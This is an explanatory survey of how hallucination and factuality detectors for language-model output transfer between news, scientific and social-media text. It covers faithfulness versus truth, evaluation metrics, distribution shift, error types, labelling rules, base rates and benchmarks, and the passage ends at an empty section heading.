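# How hallucination and factuality detectors transfer between news, scientific papers and social media

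## What a factuality detector does and how its transfer is tested

A factuality detector is a program that takes a claim or a generated text, usually with a source document, and scores whether the text is supported or true. Developers need these detectors because language models, which power chatbots and automatic summarisers, write fluent sentences that sometimes contain invented or garbled facts. Generated content that is false or that its source does not support is usually called hallucination.

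Researchers built most early detectors for summaries of news articles. Other genres, or kinds of document, include scientific papers, legal bills, meeting transcripts and social-media posts. A change of genre changes which people, things and concepts appear in a text and how they are connected, which is called an entity and relation shift. A detector that does well on one genre may do badly on another. Transfer is how much of its accuracy the detector keeps in the new genre.

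Papers on detector transfer mostly use the term "domain", which can mean a genre, a subject area such as law, or a single dataset. An in-domain test uses data from the same domain as the training data, and an out-of-domain test uses data from a different one, in whichever sense the paper uses the term.

### From a sentence to a verdict

*TRUE* (2022), which compares detectors on 11 datasets, includes a one-sentence news item reporting that the US conservative Phyllis Schlafly died at her home in Missouri at 92. The summary sentence is unsupported because it gives her age as 87, whereas "Schlafly died at home in Missouri" would be supported.

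A detector takes each sentence with the news item and returns a score, typically between 0 and 1. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a family of small checking models, counts a claim as supported if its score exceeds a threshold, normally 0.5. A good detector might give the Missouri sentence 0.97 and the wrong age 0.05 (invented figures), so the first would be labelled "supported" and the second "unsupported". If several documents could back a claim, support from any one is enough.

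Most sentences contain more than one fact. In an interview that *MiniCheck* uses as an example, one speaker expects airlines to blame both weather and labour problems, while another accepts the weather excuse but rejects the labour one. The summary says that airlines blame both and "experts disagree". The interview supports three of the four facts in that sentence but not the fourth, that experts dispute the weather excuse, so the whole sentence is unsupported. Finding the error requires combining remarks from different points in the conversation.

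To score a whole summary, the detector must also combine its sentence scores. *SUMMAC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) used an entailment model, a classifier that decides whether one text follows from another, to compare each sentence of a four-sentence document with each sentence of a three-sentence summary. The third summary sentence was unsupported. Keeping only the highest score for each summary sentence gave 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.67. Without the unsupported sentence, the mean would be 0.985. When the model compared the whole document with the whole summary, it returned 0.91 and missed the error.

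A score of 0.67 would still pass a threshold of 0.5, so the choice of threshold matters a good deal. Laban and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each dataset, using labelled validation examples. *MiniCheck* uses 0.5 for every dataset because its detector is meant to work on new material without tuning. This is the stricter test of transfer, since a threshold tuned on the target genre has already used labels from that genre.

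### Faithfulness and truth

Faithfulness is agreement with a given source document, whether or not the source is true. If the Schlafly summary added her correct year of birth, which the news item omits, the addition would be true but unfaithful. *TRUE* counts such a text as inconsistent, on the grounds that truth in the "real world" depends on the judge's own knowledge and beliefs, whereas agreement with a document is better defined.

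Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) state the difference formally in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. Let $R$ be the reference text and $c$ any claim in the answer.

- Under the faithfulness criterion, an answer is hallucinated if $R$ fails to support at least one $c$.
- Under the factual-correctness criterion, it is hallucinated if at least one $c$ contradicts $R$, or is a specific factual claim that is untrue.

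The two criteria differ only on a correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference. Both accept a correct answer with nothing added, and both flag a wrong answer or a correct answer with a false detail added.

Confusing faithfulness to a source with factual correctness can greatly distort a measurement. Valjakka and colleagues labelled 900 answers to general questions for factual correctness and then had automatic judges label the same answers. On 300 answers from one small model, GPT-5.4 with a faithfulness-style prompt wrongly flagged 144 and missed no errors. Its agreement with the human annotator, corrected for chance, was 0.02 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A prompt that separated "absent from the reference" from "contradicted or false" cut the wrong flags to 40 and raised agreement to 0.62. Claude Opus 4.7's agreement was similar with both prompts (0.69 and 0.71). Only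 the criterion changed in this comparison, whereas a transfer experiment that trains on news summaries labelled for faithfulness and tests on posts labelled for truth changes both the genre and the criterion.

Studies that use the word "hallucination" may apply different criteria. *HalluLens* (2025) uses it only for output that is inconsistent with the user's input or the model's training data. Under this definition, a model that repeats a factual error from its training data is not hallucinating.

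### The families of detector

Entailment checkers, like the sentence-pair method above, treat the source as a premise and score whether the claim follows from it. Question-answering checkers generate questions from the summary, the source or both, then answer them from each text and compare the answers. For Schlafly's age, one text gives 92 and the other 87. Trained classifiers learn to predict the verdict from labelled, often artificial, pairs. FactCC, an early example, was trained on news summaries that its developers had corrupted using rules, such as negating a sentence. All of these methods check faithfulness to the document they receive, so an entailment score does not show whether information missing from that document is true or false.

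A language model used as a judge gets the text, any source, and written instructions that determine whether it checks faithfulness or truth. In *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of six detection methods, the judge's hallucination score is one minus the share of claims it marks as supported.

Retrieve-then-verify systems try to judge whether a claim is true when it comes without a source. They split the text into claims, search for evidence (five passages per claim in *HalluScan*) and use an entailment model to check whether the evidence supports each claim. Strictly, they measure faithfulness to the search results, so a failed search can make a true claim look unsupported.

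Internal-signal detectors need no document. They use the activations or output probabilities of the generating model, and usually learn from answers marked right or wrong against an answer key, so they learn to predict truth as that key defines it. Mi, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* that these detectors require access to the model's internals and tend to miss errors the model makes with high confidence.

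A related method, semantic entropy, needs only repeated answers to the same question. It groups the answers by meaning and computes $H = -\sum p_k \log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. The entropy is 0 if five answers all agree and about 0.67 if they split three to two. It is also 0 if all five repeat the same mistake. *HalluScan* found something close to this in small models, whose wrong answers converged on common misconceptions while their correct ones varied.

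### Measuring a detector

An invented example with six claims illustrates the usual metrics. Annotators have labelled each claim and rated its accuracy from 1 to 5.

| Claim | Detector's support score | Correct label | Mean human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | supported | 4.8 |
| B | 0.90 | supported | 5.0 |
| C | 0.70 | supported | 4.0 |
| D | 0.65 | unsupported | 2.0 |
| E | 0.60 | supported | 4.5 |
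| F | 0.20 | unsupported | 1.0 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector accepts A to E and rejects F. Five of its six verdicts are right, an accuracy of 83%, but it catches only one of the two errors.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on supported claims (4 of 4) and on unsupported claims (1 of 2), which is 75%. A program that accepted every claim would score 67% on plain accuracy but 50%, the same as chance, on balanced accuracy. This matters because the base rate, the share of examples that are hallucinated, varies widely between datasets. In the six news datasets of Laban and colleagues, the share of consistent summaries ranged from about 6% to 91%.

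Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each label. A label's F1 is the harmonic mean of its precision (of the claims given the label, the share that should have it) and its recall (of the claims that should have the label, the share that get it). Here F1 is 0.89 for "supported" and 0.67 for "unsupported", so macro-F1 is 0.78.

AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a detector rates a random hallucinated example as more suspect than a random correct one, and chance is 0.5. The claims in the table form eight pairs of one supported and one unsupported claim. The detector orders seven correctly and makes one error, putting D above E, so its AUROC is 0.875. An AUROC can be based on very few hallucinated examples. One set of questions in *HalluScan* produced five hallucinated answers out of 200, and an AUROC of 0.932 reported for that set depends on those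 five.

Rank correlation compares the order of the detector's scores with the order of the human ratings. Spearman's correlation is 0.77 here. Rank correlation suits graded ratings, but *TRUE* criticises earlier work for mostly computing correlations over whole summarisation systems, which shows little about whether a detector judges a single sentence correctly.

Now suppose that an unfamiliar genre halves every score in the table. The claims stay in the same order, so AUROC and the rank correlation don't change. But every score is now below the old threshold of 0.5, so the detector rejects all six claims and balanced accuracy drops to 50%, which is no better than chance.

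Detectors often lose their ability to rank hallucinated text above correct text when they move to a new domain. Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on HaluEval, a set of question-answering, dialogue and summarisation examples with errors written by ChatGPT. In-domain, it reached an AUROC of 0.977. On SciFact, which pairs biomedical claims with research abstracts, AUROC fell to 0.515, F1 for the hallucinated label to 0.517 and accuracy to 0.349. A program that flagged all 106 test claims, 37 of them false, would get the same F1 and accuracy, so the F1 is not evidence of partial success. SciFact differs from HaluEval in how the errors were produced as well as in genre, so the drop can't be attributed to genre alone.

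### Why transfer matters in use

The obvious remedy is to train a new detector for each genre, but labels are hard to collect because an annotator has to read the whole source before judging a summary of it. Laban and colleagues note that datasets typically collect three judgements per summary, although one study needed as many as eight annotators for good agreement. They also note that the FactCC team labelled its own test data after crowdworkers disagreed too much. Datasets of real errors are hard to scale and exist largely for testing, according to *MiniCheck*, which therefore trains its detector on synthetic examples.

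Chundru and Biswas's classifier learned nothing useful from 2,100 HaluEval examples (F1 of 0.01) but reached an F1 of 0.70 with about 5,300. For SciFact, they had only 484 training examples. A model previously trained on biomedical papers reached an AUROC of 0.81 with those 484, so suitable earlier training can make up for some of the missing labels, though the model's F1 was still only 0.63.

A detector in use also has to handle whatever genre it is given. *FACTKB* (Feng, Balachandran and colleagues, 2023) observes that people run summarisers on news, social media and scientific literature. In-domain scores are a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar text. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that none of the internal-signal methods it examined beat random guessing on data unlike their training data.

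### Three test designs

The simplest design is to train a detector on one genre and test it on another without further training, as Feng and colleagues did when they trained on news and tested on scientific claims. The training data can also combine several datasets. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) trained on three sets of general questions and tested on biomedical ones, which changed the subject but kept the question-and-answer format. A single test of this kind can't show whether a low score comes from difficult test data or unsuitable training data.

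Leave-one-dataset-out testing rotates the target. The researcher trains on all datasets but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats until each has had its turn. Mi and colleagues did this with four question datasets. A classifier on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B had these macro-F1 scores, in per cent:

| Test set | Trained on the same set | Trained on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.05 | 73.90 |
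| MMLU | 69.96 | 56.19 |
| NQ_Open | 73.01 | 65.76 |
| HaluEval | 75.70 | 67.49 |

The loss is about 3 points on TriviaQA and nearly 14 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. One likely reason is that the training sets included NQ_Open, which is similar to TriviaQA, but nothing similar to MMLU. Scores in this design are higher when the pool contains similar datasets, so the results depend on which datasets the researcher includes. These datasets are also sets of questions rather than document genres.

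The full train-by-test matrix trains one detector per dataset and tests each on every dataset. Rows stand for the training data and columns for the test data, so in-domain results lie on the diagonal. For $D$ datasets and a score $T_{ij}$ for training on $i$ and testing on $j$, the transfer gap is the mean of the diagonal minus the mean of all other cells:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i} T_{ii} \;-\; \frac{1}{D(D-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} T_{ij}$$

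*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) reports such a matrix for classifiers based on individual neurons. Its values are AUROCs averaged over five language models.

| Train ↓ / Test → | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | **0.861** | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal | 0.525 | **0.796** | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
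| Financial | 0.526 | 0.595 | **0.811** | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | **0.802** | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | **0.846** | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | **0.585** |

The diagonal averages 0.783 and the other 30 cells average 0.563, a gap of 0.220. Scores in those 30 cells vary widely. Training on science and testing on law gives 0.722, while training on code and testing on general questions gives 0.470, slightly worse than chance. A small gap can also result from a weak detector. The code classifier loses only about 0.08 when tested on other domains because it barely works even on code, so a transfer gap is hard to interpret without the out-of-domain score.

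This matrix also doesn't isolate the effect of genre, because subject, task and kind of text all change together from one row to the next. Its six "domains" are tasks as different as answering trivia questions, identifying the holding of a court case, rating the sentiment of financial sentences and spotting vulnerable code, and any wrong answer counts as a "hallucination".

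## What changes between one genre and another

Most transfer experiments, like that of Vaddi and Vaddi, change several things at once, so it helps to separate them.

Let $x$ stand for a document together with a claim about it, and let $y$ be the label: 1 if the claim is hallucinated and 0 if it is supported. A labelled dataset is a sample from the joint distribution $p(x,y)$, which factorises in two ways:

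$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

The term $p(x)$ describes which texts turn up, and $p(y \mid x)$ describes how annotators label a given text. The base rate is $p(y=1)$, and $p(x \mid y)$ describes what hallucinated and supported examples look like. Statisticians distinguish three kinds of distribution shift:

- A change in $p(x)$, or covariate shift. A detector trained on election reports receives abstracts of drug trials. The texts are new, but the rule for what counts as supported is the same.
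- A change in $p(y)$, or label shift. A newspaper replaces a summariser that makes errors in half of its summaries with one that makes the same kinds of error in 5% of them.
- A change in $p(y \mid x)$, or concept shift. A case report states that a patient took ibuprofen, and the summary states that she took an anti-inflammatory drug. One team of annotators accepts the summary. Another rejects it because the drug's class does not appear in the report.

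The remedy depends on what has changed between genres. If only the base rate has changed, a new threshold may be enough. New kinds of text may require new training examples, and a new labelling rule requires new labels or instructions.

In principle, a change in $p(x)$ alone would not hurt a detector that had learned the labelling rule perfectly. But real detectors also learn shortcuts that hold only in their training data. Suntwal, Paul and colleagues (2019), in *On the Importance of Delexicalization for Fact Verification*, noticed that 31 of the 34 statements containing the phrase "American Author" in their early experiments had the same label. A detector can use that pattern to predict labels in the original dataset, but it won't help with scientific claims.

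A change of genre usually combines several shifts. If the typical errors change, the distribution of erroneous texts, $p(x \mid y=1)$, changes even when the base rate of errors, $p(y=1)$, does not. The base rate depends on both the distribution of texts, $p(x)$, and how they are labelled, $p(y \mid x)$, since $p(y)=\sum_x p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$. A stricter labelling rule therefore raises the base rate even if the texts stay the same.

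### Entities and relations

The invented sentences below show how names and relation words change between genres. Swapping one name or relation word in any of them produces a claim that the original does not support.

| Genre | Source sentence | Entity swapped | Relation swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| News article | The Senate confirmed Ana Ruiz as ambassador to Chile. | The Senate confirmed Ana Ruiz as ambassador to **Peru**. | The Senate **rejected** Ana Ruiz as ambassador to Chile. |
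| Biomedical abstract | Vemurafenib inhibits BRAF V600E in melanoma cells. | Vemurafenib inhibits **KRAS G12C** in melanoma cells. | Vemurafenib **activates** BRAF V600E in melanoma cells. |
| Social-media post | @dkarim_ got ratioed after the mods nuked the sourdough megathread. | **@lenaboats** got ratioed after the mods nuked the sourdough megathread. | @dkarim_ got ratioed after the mods **pinned** the sourdough megathread. |

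A detector trained on news learns from many labelled examples that contain names of countries and politicians and verbs like "confirmed" and "rejected", but probably from none that contain vemurafenib (a cancer drug), BRAF V600E (a mutant protein) or a user's handle. It also has few examples from which to learn that "inhibits" and "activates" are opposites, that "nuked" means "deleted", or that "ratioed" means that hostile replies outnumbered the likes.

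Unfamiliar vocabulary can cause false alarms as well as missed errors. Zelboraf is a brand name for vemurafenib, so a summary that calls vemurafenib "Zelboraf" is still faithful, but a detector without that information can mistake the change for an entity swap. "Moderators deleted a thread about bread" is a fair summary of part of one social media post but shares almost no words with it, so a detector could wrongly flag it too.

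Most detectors are built on a language model pretrained on a wide range of text, so a term that is new to the detector is usually missing only from its labelled examples. The underlying model may already capture the meaning of "inhibits", but the detector has not been trained to mark a summary wrong for using "activates" where the source has "inhibits".

Feng and colleagues argue that this kind of shift is a main reason detectors transfer badly. In their account, developers train detectors on synthetic errors in a fairly small set of documents, while entities, events and relations vary greatly over time and between domains. Detectors can also fail when the words are familiar. In the paper's opening example, a news report describes an elephant at Rabat Zoo that threw a stone and struck a girl, and existing detectors missed an error in the summary about who was hit.

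### Error types

Summarisers also make different mistakes in different genres, and even on different datasets within a genre. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) provides the standard classification, which divides errors into three levels. Semantic frame errors concern a single event, relation or state and its participants. Discourse errors concern the links between statements. Content verifiability errors are statements that a reader cannot check against the source.

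The examples below, adapted from theirs, refer to an article that contains the following facts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak. Scientists had to sequence the virus's DNA before they could run trials. A COVID-19 vaccine was unlikely to be ready that year, although trials had begun.

| Level | Error | Example |
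|---|---|---|
| Semantic frame | Predicate | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine in 2019. |
| Semantic frame | Entity | The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019. |
| Semantic frame | Circumstance | The FDA approved the Ebola vaccine in 2014. |
| Discourse | Coreference | They expect no COVID-19 vaccine this year. ("They" refers to nobody in the summary.) |
| Discourse | Discourse link | Scientists run human trials and then sequence the virus's DNA. |
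| Content verifiability | Out of article | China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine. |
| Content verifiability | Grammatical | The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started. |

Pagnoni and colleagues had three crowdworkers label every sentence of 2,250 summaries from nine systems and two news datasets. CNN/DM has articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with summaries of about three sentences. XSum has BBC articles with one-sentence summaries that reword the source more heavily. The table gives each error type as a share of a system's errors, with the range across systems.

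| | CNN/DM (5 systems) | XSum (4 systems) |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with at least one error | 43% | 92% |
| Semantic frame errors | 37–70% | 52–58% |
| Discourse errors | 20–39% | 0–2% |
| Out-of-article errors | 4–17% | 34–45% |
| Grammatical errors | 10–24% | 1–13% |

Semantic frame errors made up more than half of every system's errors on XSum, a finding Feng and colleagues cite to support their focus on entities and relations. But that total combines three categories. The largest single category on XSum was out-of-article errors, and entity knowledge does not obviously help with those, because a detector has to identify that the information is missing from the source.

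Both datasets consist of news, so the differences between the columns are not due to genre. XSum has almost no discourse errors because its summaries are one sentence long, with no links between sentences to get wrong. The mix of errors also depends on the summariser. On CNN/DM, semantic frame errors made up 70% of the errors of an early neural system but 37% of those of BART, a later pretrained model. All nine systems are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

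A detector that has learned only some kinds of error can do worse when the mix of errors changes. FactCC was trained on artificially corrupted CNN/DM text, and its Pearson correlation with human judgements was 0.36 on CNN/DM but 0.07 on XSum. Pagnoni and colleagues suggest that out-of-article errors are the cause. The size of the drop depends on the measure, though, as FactCC's rank correlation fell only from 0.33 to 0.25. FactCC was also almost useless on discourse errors, which its training data represented only with swapped pronouns.

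The mix of error types also depends on who labels them. In *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) combined nine sets of annotations of CNN/DM and XSum summaries into a benchmark called AggreFact. For four of the sets, they converted the error labels to a common scheme. The scheme separates errors that misuse information in the source (intrinsic) from errors that add information not in the source (extrinsic), and errors in noun phrases from errors in predicates.

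Two of the sets, FRANK and XSumFaith, cover the same XSum summaries, yet their error mixes looked very different, mainly in the shares of extrinsic noun-phrase errors and intrinsic predicate errors. Some of this difference comes from translating the labels. FRANK's "out of article" label, for example, can correspond to either a noun-phrase or a predicate error, and Tang and colleagues found their translation of FRANK the least accurate of the four. But the two teams also disagreed on whether some summaries contained any error at all. While building AggreFact, Tang and colleagues found 98 summaries that one team had marked consistent and the other inconsistent, and they settled these by hand.

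Individual annotators disagree in similar ways. When all three of FRANK's crowdworkers agreed that a sentence was wrong, their chance-corrected agreement on the type of error was only 0.39. They often confused wrong predicates with out-of-article information, because a relation that the article does not state could count as either. Reported differences in error mix between two genres may therefore be partly due to differences between annotation teams.

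Correct summaries also differ between datasets. XSum summaries reword their sources more than CNN/DM summaries do, so even faithful ones get low scores. For every detector Tang and colleagues examined, the best threshold was higher on CNN/DM than on XSum, so a threshold chosen on CNN/DM would reject many faithful XSum summaries.

Even errors of the same type can be easier to catch in one dataset than in another. AggreFact measured recall on summaries containing only extrinsic noun-phrase errors. QuestEval, a question-answering checker, caught 72% of them on CNN/DM and 41% on XSum. SummaC-ZS, an entailment checker, caught 82% and 49%. ChatGPT with a simple prompt did better on XSum, catching 74% compared with 63% on CNN/DM. Recall also depends on thresholds, which were set separately for each dataset, so these differences don't reflect the difficulty of the errors alone. But they suggest that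 a detector might not transfer between two genres even if both had the same mix of error types.

### Labelling rules

Annotators who agree about what a document contains often disagree about which claims it supports, mostly because they differ on how much inference and background knowledge to allow.

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried to make these cases explicit in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*. They labelled 2,044 sentences from summaries by several language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. In their definitions, $D$ is the document, $E$ is knowledge of the outside world, $s$ is the sentence and $\vDash$ means "logically implies".

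| Label | Condition | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | $D \vDash s$, and every event, relation or state in $s$ has an equivalent in $D$ | 61% |
| Implicitly supported | $D \vDash s$, but something in $s$ has no direct equivalent in $D$ | 13% |
| Contradicting | $D \vDash \neg s$ | about 3% |
| Fabricated | $D$ implies neither $s$ nor $\neg s$, and $E \cup D$ does not imply $s$ | 12% |
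| Out-dependent | $D$ does not imply $s$, but $E \cup D$ does | 9% |
| Ambiguous | different readings of the text lead to different labels | under 1% |

According to one document, in 1963 the golfer Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person ever to wear a green jacket, and by 1986 he had six. A summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan knows that Masters winners receive a green jacket and would call the summary's sentence fully supported. Anyone else would have to look up what the jacket means, so the sentence is out-dependent.

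A summary sentence can be hard to label even when checking it requires only inference from the document and no outside knowledge. Another document reports that Eugene won the right to host the 2021 athletics world championships and that Osaka's 2007 event "was also awarded without a bidding process". The summary adds that Eugene's award was not the first made without bidding. This sentence is implicitly supported, but an annotator looking for a matching sentence in the document might reject it.

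The ambiguous cases depend on how the grammar is read. In one summary, a chemical plant moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". This is accurate if "in 2007" refers to the protests, but unsupported if it refers to the move.

The choice of rule can substantially change the hallucination rate measured on the same texts. About 15% of all sentences were contradicting or fabricated, but a rule that also rejected out-dependent sentences would give a rate of about 24%. For GPT-5, about 6% of sentences were unfaithful and a further 16% were out-dependent or ambiguous, so the strictest rule, which rejects all of these, would more than triple its apparent error rate.

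A detector can also apply a different rule from the annotators. When Ding and colleagues asked language models to classify the sentences using the paper's definitions, the models usually misclassified out-dependent sentences as supported. The researchers suggest that the models used their background knowledge without identifying it as such. The paper's main accuracy test excludes out-dependent and ambiguous sentences, so it does not measure how much accuracy a detector loses when the rule changes.

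The problem is probably worse in specialised genres, where writers assume more knowledge. A cardiologist reads "the patient had an MI" as a heart attack without noticing the inference, but annotators hired to label news summaries might mark that inference as unsupported. This is a guess, because Ding and colleagues studied only summarisation and did not compare genres.

### Base rates

Error rates differ widely between datasets. Annotators found errors in 92% of FRANK's XSum summaries but in only about 6% of the GPT-5 sentences studied by Ding and colleagues, although a whole summary has more room for error than one sentence.

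Suppose that a detector is right on 80% of hallucinated texts and 80% of correct ones. Its balanced accuracy is 80% whatever the base rate, but its precision, or the share of alarms that are real, is not constant. If $\pi$ is the base rate,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.8\,\pi}{0.8\,\pi + 0.2\,(1-\pi)}$$

For 1,000 texts, this gives:

| Base rate | Hallucinated texts flagged | Correct texts flagged | Precision | F1 for "hallucinated" |
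|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 744 | 14 | 98% | 0.88 |
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 80% | 0.80 |
| 5% | 40 | 190 | 17% | 0.29 |
| 2.5% | 20 | 195 | 9% | 0.17 |

At a base rate of 50%, four out of five alarms are real. At 5%, more than four out of five are false, because 950 of the 1,000 texts are now correct and the detector wrongly flags a fifth of them. An editor who had to check every alarm would find the detector much worse, even though it still distinguishes correct from incorrect texts equally well.

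If only the base rate has changed, Bayes' rule gives an exact correction, which multiplies the odds that a text is hallucinated by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. If a detector's score is an accurate probability when half the texts are hallucinated, a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. At a base rate of 5%, those odds fall by a factor of 19, to a probability of 17%. A text would need a score of 0.95 to be as likely to be hallucinated as not. The correction requires an estimate of the new base rate, which usually means labelling a sample from the new genre. It also fails if the errors themselves have changed.

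*HalluScan* (May 2026) shows how strongly base rates can affect the transfer of thresholds. Its three "domains" are sets of questions rather than document genres, and small models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters answered them. They got 93% of answers wrong on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, 74% on Natural Questions, which come from Google searches, and 2.5% on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. For each detection method, the benchmark's developer chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on one set and applied it to all three. These are the average F1 scores over six methods, with a last row calculated here for comparison:

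| Threshold chosen on ↓ / Tested on → | ARC-Challenge | Natural Questions | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Natural Questions | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| *No detector: flag every answer* | *0.05* | *0.85* | *0.96* |

The high scores for thresholds transferred between Natural Questions and TruthfulQA are not evidence of successful transfer. *HalluScan* attributes these scores, and the low ones on ARC-Challenge, to class frequencies. The last row supports this, because a program that flagged everything would produce nearly the same pattern without any ability to detect hallucinations. It would even beat the reported 0.85 on TruthfulQA, which suggests that the search for the best threshold was incomplete. The low scores on ARC-Challenge are weak evidence too, because they rest on only five wrong answers.

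Pooling data with different base rates also lets a detector score well by recognising which dataset or system a text came from, without recognising errors. Pagnoni and colleagues found that two detectors' scores tracked human judgements much more closely across their pooled data than within any one system and dataset, so they reported correlations that control for both. *Grounding Probes* (2026) acknowledges that mixed base rates also raise pooled scores on RAGTruth, a benchmark of text generated from supplied documents. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* recommends comparing every detector with a naive classifier that uses only features of the training set.

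### Attempts to isolate one change

Researchers can study some of these components separately. They can calculate the effect of the base rate, and they can measure the effect of the labelling rule by relabelling the same texts, as Valjakka and colleagues did with their two prompts. Entities and relations are harder to isolate. No published study appears to have changed only the entities or relations in document-based examples while keeping the genre, error types, labelling rule and base rate fixed, though two experiments come close.

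Suntwal and colleagues trained an entailment model on one dataset and tested it on another, using FEVER, which pairs claims with evidence from Wikipedia, and the Fake News Challenge, which is based on news articles. When the model trained on the Fake News Challenge misjudged FEVER claims, it tended to put too much weight on nouns, and 43% of the noun phrases involved were named entities. The researchers hid these names from the model.

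The researchers then replaced each name with a tag for its type, so "Singapore Airlines" became "organization". In a better version, they numbered the tags, so the airline became "organization-c1" in both the claim and the evidence. A further version also replaced common nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with broad categories. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Text given to the model | Trained and tested on FEVER | Trained on FEVER, tested on Fake News Challenge | Trained on Fake News Challenge, tested on FEVER |
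|---|---|---|---|
| Original words | 83.4 | 48.9 | about 41 |
| Names deleted | 75.3 | 40.2 | 33.3 |
| Names replaced by type | 76.2 | 46.3 | 35.7 |
| Names replaced by numbered type | 82.3 | 53.6 | 46.5 |
| Common words replaced too | 75.3 | 46.7 | 51.8 |

Replacing names with numbered tags improved transfer between FEVER and the Fake News Challenge by about 5 points in each direction and lowered the score on FEVER by only 1 point. Using plain tags or deleting the names made transfer worse, because the model could no longer tell whether the claim and the evidence concerned the same entity, such as an airline. Specific names therefore explain some of the loss in transfer, but not most of it. With numbered tags, a model trained on the Fake News Challenge scored 65.9% on that dataset, still 12 points higher than a model trained on FEVER.

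The evidence on relations is weaker. Hiding common words, including the verbs that express relations, improved transfer in one direction and hurt it in the other, but it also hid many words that don't express relations. The two datasets also differ in the length of their evidence, and the researchers had to convert their labels because the label sets were different. The model predates the pretrained language models behind most current detectors, so the size of the effect may be different today.

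The second experiment changed the entities in the questions but kept their form. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on questions that ask a language model to choose between two scientists, given clues such as an award or a place of education. They then tested the detectors, without further training, on the same kind of question about athletes, musicians and buildings. There is no source document, and a wrong choice counts as a hallucination, so the experiment tests whether detectors can spot false answers.

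SAPLMA, a classifier that reads the model's hidden states, had a weak AUROC of 0.66 on scientists, which fell only slightly, to 0.61, on the new entities. It did better on buildings (0.68) than on musicians (0.58), although musicians seem closer to scientists, so the similarity of the entities evidently doesn't fully explain the results.

A detector designed by Tong and colleagues removes the most influential clue from the question and measures how the model's preference between the two answers changes. Its AUROC was higher on the new entities (0.92) than on the full set of scientists (0.79). The researchers do not conclude that new entities made the task easier, because they had limited the new questions to entities that the model knew, many of them famous, and their method works best when the model has the relevant knowledge. So this experiment didn't isolate the effect of changing the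 entities either.

Changing the task hurt the same detector more. With Llama as the answering model, the detector's AUROC on DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset, was 0.92 when it was trained on DROP but only about 0.61 when it was trained on TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions.

The generating model also often changes along with the dataset. *CHORD* (2026) tests the two changes separately. Ordinary trained detectors scored between 0.64 and 0.68 AUROC on a benchmark absent from their training data when the generating model stayed the same. They scored near chance when the generating model came from a different family. The training data also differed between the two tests, so the comparison is not exact, but it shows that a drop in performance blamed on a new kind of text may partly come from a new generating model.

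These results leave Feng and colleagues' explanation plausible but unproven. Their detectors were trained on machine-written summaries of news and tested on scientific claims, many of them written by people. The entities and relations differed between the two, but so did the origin of the claims, the kinds of error and the annotators' instructions.

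## Benchmarks and the genres they cover

Researchers need labelled examples from two genres to measure transfer between them. They have more than ten thousand for news, but only a few hundred, or none, for many other genres.

### News summaries

Feng and colleagues trained their detectors on FactCollect, which contains 9,567 pairs of a news article and a summary. The articles come from CNN, the Daily Mail and the BBC, and most of the summaries are machine-written. FactCollect combines four earlier sets of human annotations, with roughly half the pairs labelled factual and the rest non-factual. One of the four sets is FRANK, so Feng and colleagues had to remove it from the training data before testing on it.

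AggreFact has 9,319 summaries from nine sets of annotations, including all four in FactCollect. Some of the nine teams used crowdworkers, while others used trained annotators or did the work themselves, and they labelled anything from single words to whole summaries. The chance-corrected agreement they reported ranges from 0.34 to 0.81. Tang and colleagues converted these annotations to one label per summary, consistent or inconsistent. About 58% of the summaries come from systems older than the transformer, the design behind current language models. Only a quarter come from the newest systems, which date from around 2019.

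Some of AggreFact's labels are wrong. In *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023) looked at 101 summaries that the original annotators had marked consistent but GPT-4 had judged inconsistent. In 80 of them, GPT-4's explanation pointed to a real error. The researchers concluded that at least 6% of the samples are mislabelled.

Language models may also have already seen the articles, which is partly why *Zero-shot Factual Consistency Evaluation Across Domains* (2024) criticises the field's reliance on CNN/DM. If a detector's underlying model has seen the test articles, its news score is inflated, and the gap between news and an unfamiliar genre looks larger than it is.

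### Several tasks, few genres

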